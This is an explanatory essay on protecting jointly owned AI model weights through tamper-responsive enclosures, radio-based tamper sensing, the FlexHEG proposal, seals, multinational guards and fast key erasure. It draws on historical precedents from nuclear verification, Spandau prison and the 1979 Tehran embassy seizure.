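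The battery is a weakness of these modules. If the sensors stop when the device loses power, an attacker can tamper with it while it is off, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns. If a flat battery erases the keys instead, someone has to keep the device powered for its whole life, including in transit.

Some newer envelopes need no battery because their physical structure, called a physical unclonable function, supplies the key. The foil around the device has two layers of electrodes, and tiny manufacturing differences give each foil its own pattern of electrical capacitance. At every start, the device measures this pattern, derives a key from it and uses the key to decrypt its other secrets. For example, each of eight pairs of electrodes might give a 1 if the left one has the higher capacitance and a 0 otherwise. A drill that cuts through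 the foil changes several of these digits, so the device derives the wrong key and cannot decrypt its secrets.

Heat and age also change the pattern, so the device has to correct small errors. In the toy version, it might tolerate one wrong digit but not three. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma, because each error the device tolerates gives a careful attacker slightly more room to tamper undetected. The foil also can't protect a running device by itself, since the key is then already in memory, so the design in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) adds faster sensors. This kind of envelope would suit a key module that has to travel between countries with its power off.

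### Listening to a server, or a whole room

A mesh or foil fits tightly around one circuit board and is hard to extend to a whole server. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) instead placed two antennas inside a closed metal case and measured how radio signals travelled between them. The walls reflect the waves many times, so almost anything that enters the case changes the measurement. The system compares each measurement with a reference taken when the case was intact.

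In an empty box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. For a harder test, the researchers used a running server, where fans and changes in temperature disturb the signal. Over ten days, a robot repeatedly pushed a 1-millimetre needle 40 millimetres deep through 117 holes in the lid. With the threshold set so that normal operation never caused an alarm, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the holes, and cheap radio chips detected it at 90 to 108.

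Staat and colleagues did not test a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which might disturb the radio waves less. Each measurement also took a quarter of a second with the laboratory instrument and 0.7 seconds with the cheap chips, far longer than the IBM card takes to erase a key. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a surface with adjustable reflections inside the case, so the designer can tune the signal for better detection.

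The same idea works for a room, even if the state that controls it is dishonest. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in a steel shipping container six metres long, with 20 small motorised mirrors inside. An inspector visits once, sets the mirrors to a long series of random positions and records the radio response to each. The inspector keeps the list secret and leaves, and the host seals the room. From then on, the inspector sends the host one of the settings at short intervals, and the host has to return the room's response almost at once. In the test, moving a steel drum by about a millimetre changed the response noticeably.

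At one question a minute, an inspector would use up about 526,000 settings a year. Each measurement takes 0.4 seconds, so collecting a year's supply would take about 58 hours. The host can't measure every possible answer in advance, because the mirrors have at least 10<sup>18</sup> distinguishable settings, but it could train a neural network to predict the answers. Tobisch and colleagues estimate that this would take about 11 million measurements, or eight weeks of continuous measurement. The inspectors could install more mirrors to slow this down, or return regularly to change the room.

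Tobisch and colleagues name data centers as a possible use for room-scale sensing, but their container held empty steel drums that stayed still unless the researchers moved one. A working data center has spinning fans, changing loads and technicians who open doors. The method is therefore better suited to a locked store of spare servers, where any movement between two visits is suspicious.

### An enclosure built around the AI chip

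In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building the protection into AI hardware. Their design, FlexHEG, puts one or more AI chips and a small extra computer called the guarantee processor inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chips and everything outside, and can encrypt whatever leaves.

Joint owners could have the guarantee processor encrypt the weights so that only other approved enclosures can decrypt them. A quorum of states could set the rules that it enforces. The owners would then no longer depend on the separate CPU beside the GPU, the part that researchers broke in 2025 and 2026. Petrie and colleagues want the processor's design to be fully open, so that every state can check it. *Technical Options* suggests fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and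 acting on the majority's answer, in case one has a back door.

The processor could also require a firmware update every three months and block the chip without one. If a host seized the hardware, the chips would then stop working within three months unless the host broke the enclosure first. Petrie and colleagues separate the tamper sensors from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the self-destruction remotely. A host would probably insist on this separation because it protects against a partner who wants to destroy its data center.

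When the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure erases the keys and can also destroy the AI chip. *Technical Options* describes capacitors that apply too high a voltage to the chip, tiny fuses that permanently change its circuits, and a more experimental reactive coating that burns its surface. Erasing the keys is enough to protect the weights if the owners then refuse to trust that chip again. Destroying the chip matters more for agreements that limit what a state may compute, because an intact stolen chip can still train other models.

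FlexHEG exists only as a proposal, with prototypes of some parts. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari criticises the guarantee processor as a single point of failure and notes that nobody has published how much speed a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through it. Ansari also cites an estimate that chips with built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become widespread. A project that starts sooner would have to put its enclosures around ordinary servers.

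### Seventy-two GPUs in one casing

The rack of 72 GPUs is the obvious unit to enclose, because Nvidia's newest enclaves cover a whole rack. With standard dimensions, one design would work in many places, and *Technical Options* predicts that large enclosures would be quicker to develop than ones that fit around each chip. But an attacker who gets through one casing reaches every GPU inside.

The main engineering problem is heat. A current GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts, so 72 of them produce about 86 kilowatts, before counting CPUs and switches. Air cooling needs openings in the casing. Designers could fill these with metal foam, which lets air through but has no straight path for a probe, and monitor the foam's shape by radio. Racks of this kind use liquid cooling, which is easier to secure. The coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the casing and pass its heat to a second loop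 at the wall, so no pipe leads from outside to the chips.

Staat and colleagues say the monitoring system has to treat even a short loss of power as an intrusion, because someone could have changed the sensors while it was off. The GPUs can lose power without harm, but the sensors need a battery that outlasts any likely power cut. Otherwise a storm that cuts the power could erase the keys in every rack at once.

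Repairs are harder to plan for. At the rate of interruptions that Meta reported for its Llama 3 training run, a rack of 72 GPUs would stop about once a month. Many faults need only a restart, but some need a new part, and opening the casing defeats its purpose. The owners could instead include spare GPUs and never open it. If one GPU in 20 failed each year, a rack would lose about 11 in three years, so the owners could run 60 and keep 12 as spares. This would leave a sixth of the hardware idle, about the same loss of capacity as some measured enclave overheads. Racks in which every GPU connects through central switches can tolerate failed GPUs, but Google's AI chips are wired in a grid, where one dead chip disrupts the traffic of others.

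The alternative is to open the casing in front of witnesses. Technicians from several states would erase the rack's keys, replace the part, close the casing and record a new reference, and the custodians would then approve the rack again. This works with radio sensing but not with a wrapped mesh, which can't be closed again once opened. Every repair would briefly put a host's technician near the electronics, so the witnesses would need to know what the inside of a server should look like.

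The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm does. A training run on 100,000 GPUs has about 1,400 racks, so one false alarm per rack per year would mean nearly four a day. If each alarm destroyed a rack worth millions of dollars, no owner would accept the system. If it only erased the keys, the rack would need a new approval and a fresh copy of the weights. That takes minutes, though the run might stop in the meantime. The owners could copy IBM's two levels, so that a warm day pauses the rack, a suspicious signal erases its keys, and only clear evidence of a hole in the casing disables the chips.

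### Seals

Guards can't watch every cupboard of spare parts, so the owners would also use seals, which show that someone has opened a container but don't prevent it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, relies on seals and cameras between its inspectors' visits.

The agency's traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Each cap has random marks inside, which the agency photographs beforehand and compares after an inspector removes the seal. Another type uses a loop of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of them at random, and an inspector can photograph the resulting pattern of light on the spot. An electronic type sends light through a fibre and records the time of every opening. The British and American exercises in verifying warhead dismantlement used similar devices,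 including tags of reflective particles. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), many of these devices depend on randomness so that nobody can replace a broken seal with an identical one.

In practice, seals have a poor record. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 kinds, including electronic ones and some that guarded important material. The team found quick, cheap and simple ways to defeat all of them, and one person could defeat many in minutes. Later tests on more than 200 kinds gave similar results. Johnston argued that inspectors could catch many of these attacks if they knew what to look for, but few did.

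Expensive seals have weaknesses too. *A tamper-indicating quantum seal* (Williams, Britt and Humble, 2015) reports that an attacker can defeat ordinary fibre-optic seals by imitating their light signal. The paper's laboratory alternative uses pairs of entangled photons, which nobody can intercept and resend without leaving a trace. It detected false signals with a probability above 99.99 percent in ten seconds. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) notes that people can also block or unplug cameras, by accident or on purpose.

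Even a perfect seal reveals tampering only after it has happened. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, then ordered the inspectors out. The agency knew immediately but could do nothing except tell the world. Other states had almost four years to respond before North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon, but a thief can copy a model's weights in minutes.

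Evidence of tampering is poor protection for jointly owned weights, because a thief may need to open only one server, and learning of it a month later doesn't bring the weights back. Ansari argues that AI hardware should aim for such evidence, as the IAEA does, because no casing can keep out a state. That is sensible for a treaty that limits training, since a state would have to tamper with many chips to gain much, and inspectors would probably notice. Joint owners can still use seals for spare parts, cable ducts and machines that hold no secrets yet. If they find a broken seal in time, nobody installs the part.

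### Guards from several states

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that states jointly monitor the fences and gates of AI data centers to stop the theft of chips, which it describes as much easier to prevent than the theft of weights. It estimates that states could start within two years, largely with existing fences and cameras. The proposal is modeled on the START treaty on nuclear weapons, which put inspectors permanently at the gates of missile plants.

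That practice began with the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range missiles. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The Votkinsk plant made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled the banned SS-20's, so the Americans checked what left the gate. In March 1990, Soviet officials sent several missiles out without the X-ray scan that the Americans demanded. The inspectors could not stop the missiles, but they reported the incident, and the two governments settled the dispute. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. They gave good evidence about one plant, but they couldn't prevent Russia from developing a different banned missile elsewhere, which led the United States to leave the treaty in 2019.

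The inspectors were looking for an object several metres long. A data center's guards lack that advantage, because a terabyte of weights fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

Spandau prison in West Berlin shows how the difference matters. From 1947, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Soviet Union jointly held seven Nazi leaders there. Soldiers from the four countries took monthly turns on the walls, while warders from all four worked inside. The arrangement lasted through the Soviet blockade of Berlin and decades of the Cold War, until the last prisoner, Rudolf Hess, died in 1987. No country ever removed a prisoner on its own, and because release needed unanimity, the Soviet Union could keep Hess inside after the others were willing to free him. But the shared guard did not stop another prisoner, Albert Speer, from smuggling out thousands of pages of notes with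 the help of a sympathetic orderly.

Uranium enrichment offers a precedent for hiding a technology from the country that hosts it. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, and a French partner jointly own Enrichment Technology Company, which supplies centrifuges to plants in France and the United States as "black boxes". The company's own staff install the centrifuges, and the operators run the plants without learning how the machines are built. There is no public sign that either country has obtained the design this way. This is a weak test, because both already had nuclear weapons and other ways to enrich uranium, and stealing the design would have damaged an important partnership. Centrifuge designs have also been stolen before. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan copied them while working for a Dutch subcontractor and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme.

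A joint project would also need to protect the servers from its own guards, who are beside them every day and could attach a device in one brief visit. The usual safeguard is the two-person rule, and joint owners would also require the two people to come from different states. Choosing the states by lot isn't enough. Nine founders can form 36 pairs, and if three founders collude, three of those pairs consist entirely of colluders. Colluders would then staff one shift in 12, which with three shifts a day means every four days on average. With teams of three states, this would happen once in 84 shifts, or every four weeks. The owners would do better to fix the teams in advance, so that every shift includes states that are unlikely to cooperate against the rest. They would also have to search people on the way out and control every storage device, because the weights are the project's main secret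 and would be as easy to carry out as Speer's notes were.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data center that rival states verify together. The proposal is meant for checking compliance with agreements, but joint owners of a model could borrow the idea and choose a small host state that has little use for a stolen model, and so less motive to steal it. However, a larger neighbour could pressure or invade the host.

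### When the host seizes the building

A host state can expel foreign guards, and its army could overpower any realistic number of them. The guards' task is to delay the soldiers and raise the alarm, so that the machines can erase everything before anyone reaches them.

The American embassy in Tehran shows what happens if the erasure takes too long. When students broke in on November 4, 1979, Marines and staff held the main building for a few hours and shredded what they could. The Iranians later put many of the strips back together and published the documents. The embassy was inviolable under international law, but Iran's leaders endorsed the seizure.

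Computers can destroy their secrets much faster than a shredder can:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| A key module erases its keys | Under 1 millisecond |
| An H100 overwrites its own memory | About 30 milliseconds |
| A radio sensor measures the inside of a server | 0.25 to 0.7 seconds |
| Ordinary memory chips lose their contents without power | Seconds, or minutes if very cold |
| Soldiers get from the fence to the racks | Minutes |

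The 30-millisecond figure assumes that the H100 overwrites 80 gigabytes at its full memory speed of about 3 terabytes per second. A GPU has to overwrite the weights because it holds them unencrypted, whereas a CPU encrypts its memory and only has to destroy the key. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting an H100's memory would take computing power equal to about 11 percent of the chip's own. The GPU would then only have to destroy its key.

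Cutting the power is a slower but necessary backup. If the host has altered the software, the GPU may never carry out the command to overwrite its memory, but a switch in the power line will work even then. The owners should put that switch and its battery inside the casing.

The system should erase the keys and the GPUs' memory when the fence alarm sounds, because waiting until someone pierces a casing wastes the minutes that the guards gain by delaying intruders. During inference, erasure causes only a short interruption, since the custodians can approve a restart and reload the model within minutes. During training, the owners lose the work done since the last checkpoint. They can therefore make the fence alarm sensitive and destroy the chips only if a casing is breached.

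The host will try to avoid setting off an alarm, perhaps by ordering an evacuation because of a fire or quietly arresting the guards at home. The safest rule is for the machines to erase their secrets whenever the guards leave, for any reason. The guards could also confirm every ten minutes, with signatures from several states, that all is well, and the machines would erase their secrets if the signatures stopped. Soldiers who surprised the guards would then have at most ten minutes, unless they forced the guards to keep signing. A secret code that looks like a normal confirmation but triggers the erasure would help against that. Unlike the kill switches in Forethought's plan, these measures don't depend on a distant government acting in time.

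If the safeguards work, a host that seizes the site has the building, the hardware and the encrypted file. It has only its own key share, which is not enough to meet the quorum. But the processors still contain their signing keys, and the host has unlimited time to extract them. The other owners therefore have to remove every seized machine from the approved list immediately, before the host can use one to request a session.

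If the host state seizes the machines, the other custodians can run the model elsewhere, provided they have their own copy of the encrypted file, enough shares for a quorum and suitable GPUs. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of the four remaining states can restart it. Without a copy outside the host's territory, they would all lose the model, even though the host couldn't read it.
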